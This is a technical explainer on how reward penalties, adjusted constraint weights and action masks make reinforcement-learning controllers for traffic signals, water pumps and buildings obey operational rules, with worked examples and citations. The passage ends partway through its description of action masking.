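# Action Restrictions and Reward Penalties for Making Reinforcement-Learning Controllers Obey Urban Infrastructure Rules

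## Learned controllers and the rules they work under

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score higher. Researchers are developing reinforcement-learning controllers for traffic signals, heating and cooling in buildings, water pumps and electric loads. This equipment already operates under rules, such as a minimum green time, a rest period for a pump or a voltage limit, but a learning program starts without them. Its designer can subtract an amount from the score for each violation, or remove forbidden commands before they reach the equipment. A violation here means one instance of a broken rule, either in a command that the equipment carried out or in the resulting state.

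The need to comply with rules is one reason such controllers have stayed in simulation. In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) listed the need to meet every safety requirement at all times among the major obstacles to real use, and wrote that no learned signal controller had yet been used on a street. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) similarly criticizes learned controllers for water systems for lacking performance guarantees, especially in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

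### How a controller learns

At each decision, the controller reads a description of its surroundings, called the state, and picks one of the available commands, called the action. The state then changes, and a formula that the designer wrote turns what happened into a single number, called the reward.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, built such a controller for a simulated junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. The state holds the number of halted vehicles and their waiting time in each lane, the phase that is active and the time it has lasted. (A phase is a combination of traffic movements that have green at the same time.) The action is the length of the green, anywhere from 15 to 60 seconds. The reward is

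$$r_t = 0.3\,N_t - 0.3\,Q_t - 0.3\,\frac{W_t}{10}$$

where $N_t$ counts the vehicles that crossed, $Q_t$ the vehicles in the queue and $W_t$ their waiting time, the last two per lane. If 15 vehicles cross while 4 stand in the average lane with 60 seconds of waiting between them, the reward is 4.5 − 1.2 − 1.8 = 1.5. No term in the formula refers to a rule. The 15-second minimum sits outside it, in the range of actions that the controller can choose from.

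A good decision now may pay off only later, so the controller learns to maximise a sum of future rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the distant ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Alsaqabi set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.995, so a reward a hundred decisions ahead is weighted at about 61% of its full value. A hundred greens at that junction take between 30 and 105 minutes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same reward would count for almost nothing. The discount factor matters for rules as well as for traffic, because a low one gives little weight to harm that develops slowly after a command.

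A controller's policy is a function that assigns each action a probability in each state. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the controller can expect from there if it follows its policy. Many training methods raise an action's probability when it turns out better than expected from the state's value and lower it when it turns out worse. Müller and Sabatelli, like Alsaqabi, used proximal policy optimization, a method of this type that limits how much one update can change the policy. Alsaqabi trained the policy for 500,000 steps on simulated 24-hour days and then froze it.

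The policy usually takes the form of a neural network. Where the actions form a short list, the network computes a score $h(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{h(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b)}}$$

Two actions with scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27%. Since the exponential of any finite number is positive, no action gets a probability of exactly zero. Even a gap of 5 between the scores leaves the worse action a probability of about 0.7%. A controller that draws an action every 5 seconds, or 17,280 times a day, would pick the worse one about 116 times a day if that gap held throughout. After training, designers can have the controller always take the action with the highest score instead of drawing one, but this helps only if that action is permitted. For numerical actions, such as a green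 time in seconds, the network can instead compute the centre and width of a bell curve, from which the controller draws a number.

### What the controller decides

At a traffic signal, the controller chooses which phase comes next or how long the current one lasts. Alsaqabi fixed the order of the phases and let the controller learn only the length of each green. Müller and Sabatelli used a simulation of a junction in the German town of Lemgo and let the controller choose among eight phases, so it can skip one when nearly all the traffic comes from a single direction.

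At a waterworks, the controller chooses which pumps run. In *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022) published a simulator of a real plant with four fixed-speed pumps. Operators there normally run one pump at a time, so each minute the controller selects one pump or none. The state includes the tank level, water consumption, the time of day, the month, the previous action and the pumps' running time so far that day. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems, gives its water controller tank levels, the pressures at pipe junctions, an estimate of total demand and the time of day.

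In a building, the controller sets how much heated or cooled air each room receives. Donâncio and colleagues describe a design by Wei and colleagues that uses a separate neural network for each zone to pick its airflow rate from a list. On an electric network, the controller may set a battery's charging power, change a transformer's setting or choose when a water heater switches on.

### Three forms of rule

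Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing a safety limit into a learning problem. They differ in whether the limit applies at every step or to a sum over time, and in whether it must hold on average or with certainty. For an engineer enforcing a rule on a piece of equipment, it helps to start with a simpler classification, based on what one must know to tell whether the next command will break the rule. This divides operational rules into command rules, state rules and aggregate rules.

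**Command rules** limit the controller's next command based on what it has itself recorded. The standard example is minimum green. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, explains that drivers need time to react to a green and expect it to last, and that ending it too soon raises the risk of rear-end crashes. Typical minimums are 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn and 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit above 40 miles per hour. Where pedestrians cross without a push button, the green must also cover their walking and clearance times. Maximum green caps the delay to other road users and ends a green that a broken detector would otherwise hold.

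At the Lemgo junction, one phase must run for at least 10 seconds so that pedestrians can cross, and the signal cannot change from east–west green to north–south green without some seconds of red on all sides. Checking either rule before the command goes out requires only a clock and the current phase, not a forecast. Müller and Sabatelli write the general case as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each change between phases, given the sequence of past phases and how long each lasted. Pumps have rules of the same form. *Polyhedral Relaxations for Optimal Pump Scheduling of Potable Water Distribution Networks* (2022) includes a minimum time on and a minimum time off.

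A rule's form does not depend on how serious the rule is. During training, Müller and Sabatelli saw controllers go from east–west green to all red and straight back to east–west green, because new cars had arrived from those directions in the meantime. The sequence met every safety requirement at the junction, but it puts drivers under stress. A rule against it is again a command rule, since applying it requires only the record of recent phases.

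**State rules** limit a physical quantity that a command affects only later, or only in part. The plant that Donâncio and colleagues modelled must keep at least 3 metres of water in its tank so that operators have a reserve for unexpected events. *Learning-Augmented Online Control* gives the example of a conference centre that depends on its tank for fire protection.

The plant's tank holds 16,000 cubic metres at a depth of 10 metres, or about 1,600 per metre. If the town draws 400 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps deliver, the level falls by 25 centimetres an hour. That is about 4 millimetres per one-minute decision, so no single command appears to cause the drop. If the tank stands at 3.1 metres when consumption rises above what the available pumps can supply, the level will soon fall below 3 metres whatever the controller does next, because the mistake was made hours earlier.

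Judging a command against a state rule requires a model of the equipment and some bound on outside conditions. Room temperature, for example, lags behind the heating, while voltage responds almost at once but depends partly on what the neighbours switch on. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a corresponding distinction between explicit constraints, which have a formula that one can check numerically, and implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and a learned function has to estimate whether an action complies. Command rules are explicit. With state rules, comparing today's tank level with 3 metres is easy, but predicting the level a command will lead to is much harder.

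**Aggregate rules** limit an average or a total, such as the mean delay at a junction or the energy that a building uses in a month. The most popular mathematical form in the survey by Wachi and colleagues belongs here. Each step has a cost $c$ as well as a reward, and the controller must keep the expected discounted sum of costs within a threshold $\xi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{\,h}\, c(s_h, a_h)\Big] \le \xi$$

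This formula constrains an expectation, so a controller that starts a pump 5 times on half the days and 15 times on the other half satisfies a daily limit of 10, even though it exceeds 10 on half the days. Wachi and colleagues list a stricter version in which the total must stay within the threshold with probability one. The discount factor on costs, $\gamma_c$, can also distort a plain count. At 0.995 per one-minute step, a pump start in the last minute of the day would weigh less than a thousandth as much as one in the first minute, so a true daily count needs a factor of 1.

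When a rule limits mean delay, the operator usually cares about the average, and no single command breaks the limit. A long red light on a side street delays drivers there but may reduce delay for everyone else.

### How a counter changes the form

Some limits on totals become command rules once the controller keeps count. For example, under a limit of ten pump starts a day, a controller whose state holds only the tank level and the demand cannot distinguish the third start from the eleventh. *SCPO* (2023) gives a small example with ten steps and a cost budget of five. The budget runs out at the fifth step, and the controller must then switch to the zero-cost action. Because the state looks the same as before, the controller can only guess when to switch.

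Suppose the state also includes $k$, the number of starts so far that day. The command "start" is allowed while $k$ is below 10 and blocked until midnight once $k$ reaches 10. The limit is now a condition on the next command that depends only on a record, like a minimum green. This makes the problem larger, since each former state splits into eleven, one for each value of $k$. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the controller needs to remember only the running total of past costs, not their whole history.

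The conversion is this simple because the controller issues every start itself and each start adds exactly one to the total. An energy budget is harder to convert because consumption over the next hour depends on the weather, so the conversion needs an upper bound on what each command could use as well as the running total. A limit on mean delay can't be converted this way at all, because arriving traffic adds to the delay whatever the signal shows.

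A counter does not resolve conflicts between rules either. If a pump is limited to ten starts a day and stops at noon after its tenth, it must stay off for the rest of the day, even if the tank is falling towards its minimum level.

Donâncio and colleagues add a yes-or-no flag to the state to help prevent water from standing so long that it loses quality. The flag records whether the tank's water level has dropped below 6 metres that day, and the reward includes a bonus for the first time it does. The flag makes the drop easy to reward, but a midnight deadline is no reason to forbid any particular command at noon, because it rules out commands only when time is running short.

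### A junction with two phases

An invented junction will serve as the running example. In phase A the east–west road has green, in phase B the north–south road. Every 5 seconds the controller chooses between two actions, "keep" and "change". A green lasts at least 10 seconds and at most 60. Each change takes a clearance interval of 5 seconds, the yellow and all-red time that lets the junction empty, and during it the controller has no choice to make. (National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual, Second Edition* lists this period as the change interval.)

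The state consists of the phase, the seconds of green so far and the number of vehicles waiting on each road. The reward at each step is minus the total number waiting. The rules allow only "keep" when the green has lasted 0 or 5 seconds, either action from 10 to 55 seconds, and only "change" at 60 seconds. A full cycle through both phases therefore takes 30 to 130 seconds.

Suppose that A has been green for 5 seconds, its last car has gone, and twelve cars wait on the north–south road. Changing now instead of at 10 seconds gets those twelve cars moving one step sooner and avoids a reward of −12. No term in the reward counts against changing early. With forty cars queueing on A and one on B, the same arithmetic favours keeping A green past 60 seconds. The conflict also arises beyond invented junctions. FHWA cites simulations by Lin in which delay was lowest with minimum greens under 4 seconds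 and tended to rise slightly between 4 and 8, so a reward that counts only delay can favour shorter greens than many drivers expect.

A reward penalty reduces the controller's reward whenever it breaks a rule, with a weight that the designer fixes or an algorithm adjusts during training. An action mask sets the probability of every currently forbidden action to zero before the controller chooses. At 5 seconds of green, it would leave only "keep". Action replacement lets the controller choose freely, then swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one. Action projection swaps a forbidden action for the nearest permitted one and is usually used with numerical commands. At Alsaqabi's junction, it would change a 12-second green to 15 seconds. Replacement and projection happen in a safety layer, a component between the controller and the equipment. Masks, replacement and projection are together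 called action restrictions.

The comparison between penalties and restrictions turns on three questions:

- What does the method guarantee? The strongest answer is a hard guarantee, a proof that no violation occurs at any step, in training or in use, as long as stated assumptions hold.
- What happens to learning, both to its speed and to the quality of the controller that comes out of it?
- What can an outsider, such as a regulator or a city's own traffic engineers, verify without taking the designer's word for it?

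## Reward penalties with fixed and adjusted weights

A reward penalty leaves the controller free to choose any command and changes only what the choice earns. If $r_t$ is the original reward, the controller trains on

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - w\,v_t$$

where $v_t$ is 1 in a step that breaks the rule and 0 in any other, and $w$ is the weight.

### When a violation pays

The reward at the two-phase junction can be counted in vehicle-seconds. A step lasts 5 seconds, so each waiting car reduces the reward by 5 per step. Suppose that phase A has been green for 5 seconds and its queue has emptied, while eight cars wait on the north–south road. Changing now, one step before the minimum green time, gets them moving 5 seconds sooner and saves 40 vehicle-seconds. With a penalty weight of 50, this saving is 10 less than the penalty, so the best policy keeps the green. If sixteen cars are waiting during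 a surge, changing early saves 80 vehicle-seconds, which is 30 more than the penalty, so the best policy breaks the rule.

With a penalty weight of 50, a perfectly trained controller would end the green early whenever more than ten cars were waiting, because the reward gained would then exceed the penalty. Its violations would cluster in the busiest periods, so a test in light traffic would find none of them.

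How $v_t$ counts violations also matters. If every early change carries a penalty of 50, changing at 0 seconds of green saves twice as much as changing at 5 seconds for the same penalty. With six cars waiting, a change at 5 seconds saves 30, which is less than the penalty, while a change at 0 seconds saves 60, which is more. This encourages the worse violation. With a penalty of 50 for each missing 5-second step, both changes break even at ten cars.

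The obvious remedy is a larger weight. Suppose each road can hold 30 cars. An early change directly saves at most 300 vehicle-seconds, but it also alters the queues for minutes afterwards, so its full benefit could be greater. The range of possible rewards gives a crude upper bound on that benefit. The reward per step lies between −300, with 60 cars waiting, and 0. With a discount factor of 0.98, the discounted sum of rewards lies between −300/(1 − 0.98) = −15,000 and 0, so no violation can gain more than 15,000. Any weight above 15,000 keeps the best policy within the rule, provided that a permitted command is available at every step. A minimum green meets this condition because "keep" is always permitted. With Alsaqabi's discount factor of 0.995, the bound rises to 60,000.

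Discounting weakens a penalty more when the violation comes long after the command that led to it. At 0.98 per step, a penalty 100 steps away counts for $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$ of its size, so a penalty of 50 shrinks to less than 7. Deterring an immediate gain of 40 would take a weight of about 300. At a waterworks with one-minute decisions, a pump left off to save electricity might bring the tank below its minimum level five hours later. Over those 300 steps, the penalty shrinks to 0.0023 of its size, and deterring the same gain would take a weight of about 17,000. A discount factor of 0.995 would lower the required weight to about 180, but it would also discount everything else in the controller's reward less.

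### A finite penalty can be enough

The theorem most favourable to penalties comes from *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers a system with failure states that it must never enter, such as a tank level below 3 metres. The system's safe set contains the states from which some sequence of commands avoids failure for ever. The paper proves that if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy that starts in the safe set stays there and earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. These policies remain optimal if the penalty is raised further, because they never incur it.

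The proof compares values inside and outside the safe set. Outside it, failure follows within some maximum number of steps $T$ whatever the controller does, so a larger penalty lowers the value of all those states without limit. Inside it, a policy that never fails avoids the penalty entirely, which puts a floor under the value. Once the penalty is large enough, no optimal policy crosses the boundary. In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

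$$w^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside the safe set, $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a command that leads to a state outside it, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for a command that leads to a state inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that any state in the safe set has under the best policy that never fails.

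Suppose that pumping costs between 0 and 1 per minute and the discount factor is 0.98. Then $R_{\text{out}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are 0, $R_{\text{stay}}$ is −1 and $V_{\min}$ is at worst −50. A weight of about 51 is enough if failure is immediate, but the weight that is enough rises to 385 if failure can take 100 steps, and to roughly 22,000 if it can take 300. Massiani and colleagues point out this exponential growth and recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. At the waterworks, that would mean a penalty at the level from which the pumps can no longer catch up with demand. A designer needs some knowledge of both the pumps and demand to locate that level.

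The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. In a simulation of a satellite with a radial thruster, Massiani and colleagues tried several rewards for holding a steady orbit. With a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty sufficed. When they rewarded every position near the target, whatever the satellite's speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, since the satellite could collect rewards in states from which it was bound to fail. Making high speed and thrust reduce the reward raised the necessary penalty to at least 136. A reward that subtracts delay or electricity use belongs to this last type, because it is negative even when the controller obeys every rule.

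### What the theorem requires

The theorem applies to optimal policies, which training only approximates. Its proof also treats the values of different states as independent, but a neural network shares parameters across states, so lowering the values outside the safe set can change those inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. They also warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, so they expect the smallest sufficient weight to work best.

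Designers usually can't compute that weight. The formula requires the longest time to failure and the lowest value anywhere in the safe set, and a designer who knew both would already know most of what is needed to avoid failure. In practice, designers raise the weight until their tests show no violations, which doesn't prove that it exceeds the threshold.

The system must also start in the safe set. No penalty can save a tank that is already bound to fall below its minimum.

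Finally, the theorem assumes that each command has one fixed result and that the time to failure has an upper bound. Traffic and water demand, however, vary randomly. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to such systems if the safe set includes only states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to harm performance and suggest limiting risk instead.

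The minimum-green rule easily meets most of these conditions. A permitted command is always available, and an early change breaks the rule at once. The bound of 15,000 depends only on the size of the queues and the discount factor, and it also holds for random arrivals. The remaining difficulty is that the policy must be optimal, and the size of the weight does not directly affect whether it is.

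### Randomness leaves a remainder

Many training algorithms keep the controller exploring by adding a bonus to its reward. The bonus equals a temperature $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. With this bonus, the optimal policy is a softmax with scores $q(s,a)/\alpha$, where $q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, including penalties and future bonuses. Every action therefore keeps some probability, however large the penalty. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, conclude that no finite penalty reproduces the never-failing policy exactly. They prove instead that, for any tolerance $\delta$ above zero, the optimal policy gives each action that leaves the safe set a probability of at most $\delta$ once the penalty weight exceeds some finite value.

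With eight cars waiting at the junction, changing the signal early improves the reward by 40, before any penalty. If the temperature is 10 and the two actions are otherwise equally good, a penalty weight of 50 puts "keep" ahead by 10, but the optimal policy still changes early 27% of the time. A weight of 100 reduces this to 0.25%, and reducing it to one in a million requires a weight of about 178, or 316 if the temperature is doubled. Massiani and colleagues likewise found in grid-world tests that a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

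A designer can avoid the remainder by turning off the randomness after training. If the penalty weight is above some finite value, a controller that always takes the optimal policy's most probable action never leaves the safe set. The entropy bonus also favours states with many safe actions, which tends to keep the controller away from the boundary. Massiani and colleagues rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold it, and set a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. Controllers trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and coped with stronger disturbances to their commands. Keeping that margin reduced their reward somewhat, and in a second test, with a hopping robot, some high-temperature controllers stood still.

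### Adjusting the weight to meet a limit

Many operational rules specify how much of something is allowed, but a fixed weight sets only the size of the penalty for a violation. A constrained decision process keeps the limit in the learning problem by having the controller maximise its reward subject to a threshold on expected cost, as in the formula for aggregate rules.

A common way to solve such a problem is to penalise the cost and adjust the weight, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured average cost $\hat C_k$ with the threshold $\xi$:

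$$w_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; w_k + \eta\,(\hat C_k - \xi)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. Suppose that mean delay on a side street must not exceed 40 seconds, the weight is 2 and the step size is 0.1. A round with a mean delay of 50 seconds raises the weight to 3, and another with 44 seconds raises it to 3.4. If the delay then drops to 35 seconds, the weight falls to 2.9 and other traffic counts for relatively more. The designer sets the limit in seconds and doesn't have to guess the weight needed to meet it.

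The adjustment comes late, however, because the weight rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, and the policy then needs time to respond. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe a resulting cycle in which the controller breaks the limit while the weight is small, then becomes overcautious when the weight grows too large, after which the weight falls again. Their algorithm adds a temporary correction when the cost exceeds its limit. The correction grows with the excess and is smaller where a small change in the policy already has a large effect on the cost.

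Belouadah and colleagues compared their method with eleven others on nine simulated robot tasks, each with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. Over the last 100 rounds of training, their method's average cost was below the limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lag, a standard algorithm with an adjusted weight, ended above the limit on four, with a worst result of 30.5. Belouadah and colleagues note that their correction relies on accurate estimates of how the cost responds to the policy, and that these estimates become noisy when costs are rare or jump abruptly. Violations of a minimum green time would produce this kind of cost, with long runs of zeros and an occasional 1.

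### A task that no fixed weighting specifies

Some limits cannot be enforced with any fixed weight. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ the controller must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at $R_0$. A rule that two standby pumps must each run for a third of the time would be similar. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, because the controller then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

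We now replace the two requirements with rewards. A step at $R_0$ earns 1, a step at $R_1$ earns $w_1$, and a step at $R_2$ earns $w_2$.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to $R_0$ at every opportunity and spends half its time there. That leaves only half for $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, when they need two thirds.
- If either weight is above 1, the best policy settles at the place with the larger weight and never leaves.
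- If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same. The coin-tossing policy is among the best, but so is staying at $R_1$ for ever.

The correct weights are therefore known, and they still don't tell the learning algorithm which policy to choose.

This is compatible with *Safe Value Functions*, because a rule that requires a share of time differs from one that must hold at every step. To spend a third of its time at $R_1$, the controller must sometimes choose "stay" and sometimes "leave" in what looks like the same state. A penalty can make one choice better or both equally good, but it can't specify a proportion. When a rule forbids an action outright, the penalty only has to make that action worse than the alternatives, and every sufficiently large weight does so.

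Massiani and colleagues make the same distinction with an example in which some risk of failure is acceptable and the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. The controller always takes that action if the penalty is below 10, never takes it if the penalty is above 10, and is indifferent at exactly 10. If the permitted risk is zero, any penalty above 10 gives the right policy.

### What adjusted weights guarantee

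Weights that keep changing solve the three-place problem, which no fixed weights can. In the simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the weight on $R_1$ rises while the controller spends too little time there. When it passes 1 and exceeds the weight on $R_2$, the controller goes from never staying at $R_1$ to always staying. The weight then falls and the controller switches back. Neither policy meets the requirement alone, but alternating between them brings the average share of time at $R_1$ to a third. The weight records how far the controller has fallen behind, much as the counter records pump starts.

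Engineers therefore cannot stop the updates and install the resulting controller, as Alsaqabi did after training with a fixed reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the weights to the state, train the controller for many different weights, and keep updating them while the controller operates. In a larger test, a controller had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

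Their theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the long-run average of each cost stays within its limit. The average reward comes within a small margin of the best possible, and the margin shrinks with the step size. The proof also requires bounded costs and a measured average that is correct in expectation.

A constraint on a long-run average does not limit what happens on any particular day. If a thousand greens end too early in the first week, they have no effect on an average over unlimited time, provided that the later record is good enough. This may be acceptable for the mean delay on a side street, but not for the minimum green that pedestrians need, because an extra-long green later does not help someone who was caught in the road.

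Setting the limit to zero does not solve this. The theorem assumes a strictly feasible policy, one that satisfies every limit with some margin. When the limit applies to the number of violations, a limit of zero leaves no margin, because no policy can commit fewer than zero. Under the update rule, the weight then rises after every round with a violation and never comes down. It may eventually pass a threshold like the one in *Safe Value Functions*, but each increase requires at least one violation. Even a long-run average of exactly zero permits any finite number of violations.

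A limit slightly above zero restores the assumption that a strictly feasible policy exists, but it permits some violations. With a limit of one violation per thousand decisions, a controller that decides every 5 seconds could break the rule about 17 times a day and still comply. *CSPO* also assumes a strictly feasible policy.

### Penalties with a memory

Penalties can enforce a limit on a total more effectively if the controller tracks the running total. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state and penalise only runs whose total exceeds the limit. They also divide each penalty by the discount at that step, so a late violation weighs as much as an early one.

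Suppose that a pump may start ten times a day and that the operator accepts going over this limit on 5% of days. The best policy without any limit has an average reward of 500 a day, and the best policy that never exceeds the limit averages 440. Ignoring the limit can therefore add at most 60 a day, so an optimal policy's penalties will average no more than 60 a day. If the penalty for each day over the limit is at least 1,200, such days can make up no more than 60/1,200 = 5% of all days. In the scheme that Jiang and colleagues propose, the penalty is the weight times the day's number of starts, so a weight of 120 is enough.

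They derive a similar bound for limits on the expected total. As the weight goes to infinity, the optimal policy approaches the best policy that never exceeds the limit. Most of these results show that the policy meets the limit, but not how much reward it gives up by being too cautious. To reduce this caution, their training algorithm lowers the weight by 5% whenever the highest total in recent runs is within the limit, down to a set minimum. Like the theorem on safe value functions, the bounds apply to optimal policies, and they depend on two values, 500 and 440 in the example, that the designer would have to find by solving both problems.

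### Where a price is the right tool

The great practical advantage of penalties is that they only require a way to detect a violation after it has happened. For a state rule such as a minimum tank level, the designer doesn't need the forecast that a restriction would require. Penalties also work with any standard training algorithm. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied their constraints and outperformed a well-known algorithm built for constrained problems.

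A penalty can also reflect how badly a rule is broken. An office that is half a degree too warm is slightly uncomfortable, while one that is four degrees too warm may drive people out. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the penalty for the larger error is 64 times that for the smaller one. A hard limit treats both as the same failure and gives the controller no reason to improve on a temperature just inside the limit.

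In some cases, breaking a rule does more good than harm. With forty cars on A and one on B, extending A's green 5 seconds past a 60-second maximum delays only one driver, by 5 seconds. A penalty may therefore work better than a ban when the maximum is meant to limit delay. It works badly when the maximum is meant to guard against a broken detector, because the controller's calculation includes the false queue, and the apparent benefit of serving that queue may outweigh the penalty.

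Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They write about deep learning in general. Part of their argument, like the three-place example, is that in some problems every fixed weight leads to either a violation or needless caution. Their example minimises $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ must not exceed some limit. The solution is where $\sin x$ equals the limit. But if one adds $\sin x$ to the objective with a fixed weight, the minimum is always at one end of the range, and it switches ends as the weight passes 1.

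Ramirez and colleagues also object to how much tuning fixed weights need. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. With an adjusted weight, 15 of 20 step sizes did. The classifier with the adjusted weight was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

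The argument most relevant to regulation is about accountability. Anyone can check a limit such as "no green under 10 seconds", and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight from 50 to 30 also relaxes the rule, but it can pass for routine tuning. Someone who finds a weight of 50 in a configuration file can't tell whether to expect one violation a year or a hundred a day.

Ramirez and colleagues qualify their claim. They accept penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that adjusted weights may oscillate, and that a limit met in training may not hold on new data. They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation of a limit, not the limited quantity itself. This exemption covers a penalty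 on early greens, which applies only when the controller breaks the rule. The objection that a fixed weight may miss the right solution is therefore weak here, and *Safe Value Functions* gives a reason to expect that a large enough weight will work. The objections about tuning and accountability still apply.

Adjusted weights are only one of the alternatives that Ramirez and colleagues recommend. They advise enforcing a requirement directly when the permitted solutions have a simple enough structure, so that the requirement holds throughout training. Command rules such as minimum green time are simple enough to enforce this way.

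## Removing forbidden actions before the controller chooses

A designer can prevent the controller from choosing forbidden commands in two ways. If a command is always forbidden, the designer can leave it out of the action space, which is the fixed list or range of commands that the controller can issue. If a command is forbidden only some of the time, such as "change" at 5 seconds of green, the designer can use an action mask, which removes the command from the available options at each decision where it is forbidden.

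### Action spaces without forbidden commands

At the Lemgo junction, traffic from each of the four directions has its own signal, and so do two sets of pedestrian crossings. Six signals that can each be red or green have 64 combinations, and many of these would send streams of traffic into each other. Müller and Sabatelli therefore have the controller choose from eight phases, one of which is all red, instead of setting each signal separately. However badly training goes, the controller can't give green to east–west and north–south traffic at once, because none of the eight phases does so.

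The list is only as safe as the phases in it, and some of the eight contain partly conflicting movements. For example, when all traffic from the east and west has green, drivers turning left must wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic.

*SIGMA* (2026), another design for a signal controller, stores this knowledge in a fixed table with a row for each of eight phases and a column for each of 16 movements through the junction. The controller selects a row but can't edit the table, so an engineer who checks its 128 entries has checked every combination of greens the controller could request.

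For a numerical command, the equivalent is a bounded range. Alsaqabi also fixes the yellow at 3 seconds, so the controller chooses only the length of the green, between 15 and 60 seconds. A number drawn from a bell curve can be arbitrarily large or small, so the software must convert it into a permitted time. It could squeeze the number into a value $u$ between −1 and 1 and set the green to $37.5 + 22.5u$ seconds. No value of $u$ then gives a forbidden green, such as 12 seconds, so action projection has nothing to correct.

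A fixed action space offers the same actions regardless of what happened before, so it can't enforce rules about their order. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) uses a simulator with four phases that change instantly, with no yellow or all-red time. Each phase is harmless on its own, but on a real street an instant switch from north–south to east–west green would release cars into a junction that others had not yet left. The paper leaves clearance intervals to future work and describes the simplification as standard practice in research on learned signal control.

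In *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026), the simulation inserts 3 seconds of amber and 2 seconds of all red between phases, whatever the controller chooses. The controller picks one of four phases and a green time of 8 to 45 whole seconds, which makes 4 × 38 = 152 actions. It may not choose the same phase twice in a row. Without that ban, it could choose the same phase for 45 seconds twice and produce a 90-second green, so the 45-second limit would not cap the green time. The 38 forbidden actions depend on the previous phase, so a fixed list can't express the ban.

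### How a mask works

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes masking with a function that returns 1 if a check has verified an action as safe and 0 otherwise. Any action the check can't verify is treated as forbidden, so a cautious check may exclude some harmless actions, but a sound one never allows a harmful action. For a minimum green time, the check requires only a clock and excludes no actions unnecessarily.

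Let $m(s,a)$ be the result of the check. The masked policy is the softmax from the first section with the forbidden actions removed:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,e^{h(s,a)}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{h(s,b)}}$$

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, illustrate the procedure with four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$. The network gives each of them a score of 1, so without a mask each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose that $a_2$ is forbidden. The program then takes three steps:

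1. It replaces the score of $a_2$ with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000.
2. It applies softmax to the new scores, which gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.
3. It draws an action from these probabilities.

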